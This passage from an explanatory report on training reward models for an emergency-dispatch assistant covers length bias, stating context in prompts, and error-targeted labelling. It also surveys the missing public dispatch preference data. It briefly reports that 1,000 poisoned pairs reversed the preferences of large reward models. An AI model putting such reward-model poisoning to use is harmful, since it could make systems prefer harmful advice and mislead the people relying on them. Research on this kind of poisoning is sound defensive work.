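| The earlier HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 68.6% |

The new data helped, but training one model on all of it worked worse than training separate models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the subsets treat style. The English model picked the correct answer 84.6 per cent of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8 per cent of the time when the wrong answer was longer. For the multilingual model, the figures were 84.7 and 78.3 per cent. More varied tasks therefore didn't remove length bias. A developer who needs short answers might do better with the multilingual subset, even for a service in English.

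The English reward model nevertheless produced the better policy in their tests. It raised a policy's MT-Bench score, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, from 8.29 to 9.24 out of 10, while the multilingual one raised it to 8.81. The judge's bias toward long answers may explain part of that lead.

The dataset still has gaps for an emergency service. Its 13 languages don't include Arabic or Hindi, and Vietnamese makes up only about 190 samples, or 0.5 per cent of the total. If 5 per cent of a service's calls were in Vietnamese, the ratio for those prompts would be about 10. The prompts come from people's conversations with chatbots, and the team filtered out those with profanity, harmful content or personal information. Many emergency calls contain at least one of these.

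### Stating the situation in the prompt

Which of two answers is better can also depend on the situation. The dispatcher needs the short answer during a call, but someone planning next week's transfers may want the long one. If the data record only the choice, the reward model has to infer the situation. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), Pitis, Xiao and colleagues tested whether putting the situation in the prompt helps.

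They divide the possible error into two parts:

error ≤ error in judging the answers in the true context + error from assuming the wrong context

A developer with one task usually knows the context. Stating it in the reward model's input should largely remove the second part, provided the context affects the model's scores.

To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo generate prompts, each with two answers and two contexts that favoured different answers. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An answer about nutrition and history suits a student on a nutrition course, while one about profits suits a student in a business competition. One version of the data gives the context as a short criterion, and the other describes the situation. People checked 100 samples from each version and agreed with at least 95 per cent of the labels. The table gives each model's accuracy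 on the test set.

| Model | No context | Criterion | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, 7 billion parameters | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model fine-tuned to use context | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

Without fine-tuning, both models used an explicit criterion better than a description of the situation. A developer might therefore do better to write "prefer the answer that identifies the right hospital soonest" than to explain that a dispatcher is on the phone. Fine-tuning almost removed the difference, but the training examples were synthetic and of the same kind as the test set. Training on them raised accuracy with context from 67.9 to 78.7 per cent on a dataset that other researchers built.

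Models sometimes failed to use the context at all. When the prompt called for the worse answer, the ordinary reward model still matched the original human preference 64.8 per cent of the time, and the fine-tuned one 51.8 per cent. A model that followed the instruction would rarely have matched it. Before relying on a stated context, a developer can reverse it and check that the scores reverse too.

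The context also has to be right. On 1,000 real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a context that GPT-4 guessed from the prompt and answers raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy only from 77.2 to 78.1 per cent. When GPT-4 could also see which answer the person had chosen, accuracy rose to 90.9 per cent. That figure is an optimistic upper bound, because the context could reveal the choice.

A developer who can't describe users' preferences may be able to infer them from a few choices. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label preferences for each. The fine-tuned model matched these labels 52.8 per cent of the time with no profile, 76.2 per cent with a profile inferred from 32 choices, and 80.3 per cent with the true profile. A developer could therefore start by collecting a few dozen comparisons from working dispatchers, although real people may be less consistent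 than simulated ones.

### Collecting labels where the reward model fails

Labelling resources go further if annotators concentrate on comparisons that the reward model gets wrong. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, did this in eight rounds. In each round, they trained a reward model on comparisons labelled by language models and tested it on a set that people had verified. They then searched a large pool of public comparisons for ones similar to those in the test set, taking more where the reward model did badly:

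number of similar comparisons = 8 if the model chose wrongly, otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

When the reward model gave the correct choice a probability of 0.6, the search retrieved four similar comparisons. At 0.95, it retrieved only one. Several language models labelled the new comparisons, using similar human-labelled examples as a guide. These rounds produced about a million pairs. An automatic stage then extended the process to the rest of a 40-million-pair collection, and the final training set had 26 million pairs.

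The 8-billion-parameter Qwen reward model averaged 79.3 per cent across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues also changed the amount of data and the labelling, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the targeting of errors.

The method can find only failures that resemble something in the human-verified set. If that set contains no emergency calls, nothing directs the search toward them. A large training set also doesn't protect a reward model from later damage. Puri and Prakash used 1,000 pairs to reverse the preferences of reward models from this series, which were originally trained on about 26 million pairs.

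### The lack of public data on emergency response

Searches of the research literature up to October 2026 found question-answering benchmarks on emergency topics but no public preference dataset for emergency response. One may still exist on a dataset-sharing site. The closest match was *Sim911* (2024), which describes a simulation that uses a language model to train US emergency (9-1-1) dispatchers. Training a reward model instead requires judgments of which answer would serve a dispatcher better.

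General collections don't fill the gap. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the eight sources of RLHFlow, a public mixture of about 796,000 samples. The sources include general conversations, Reddit discussions, safety judgments and reasoning problems, but none is devoted to emergencies.

Suppose none of those samples concerned dispatch. If a developer added 1,000 that did, they would make up about 1 in 800 of the total. The ratio for a policy that handles only dispatch would then be about 800, and lowering it to 10 would take about 88,000 dispatch comparisons. Counting each of the 1,000 many times would also lower the ratio, but Gao and colleagues found that repeating comparisons barely helped.

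Fine-tuning an existing reward model on dispatch comparisons alone takes far fewer of them, since 1,000 pairs were enough to change the Skywork models' preferences. The politeness control shows that this is risky even when the answers are sound. The developer should therefore mix in general comparisons and measure how often the adapted model prefers harmful advice on other subjects. The dispatch comparisons should include calls in each dialect and language the service receives, and the developer should report accuracy separately for each.
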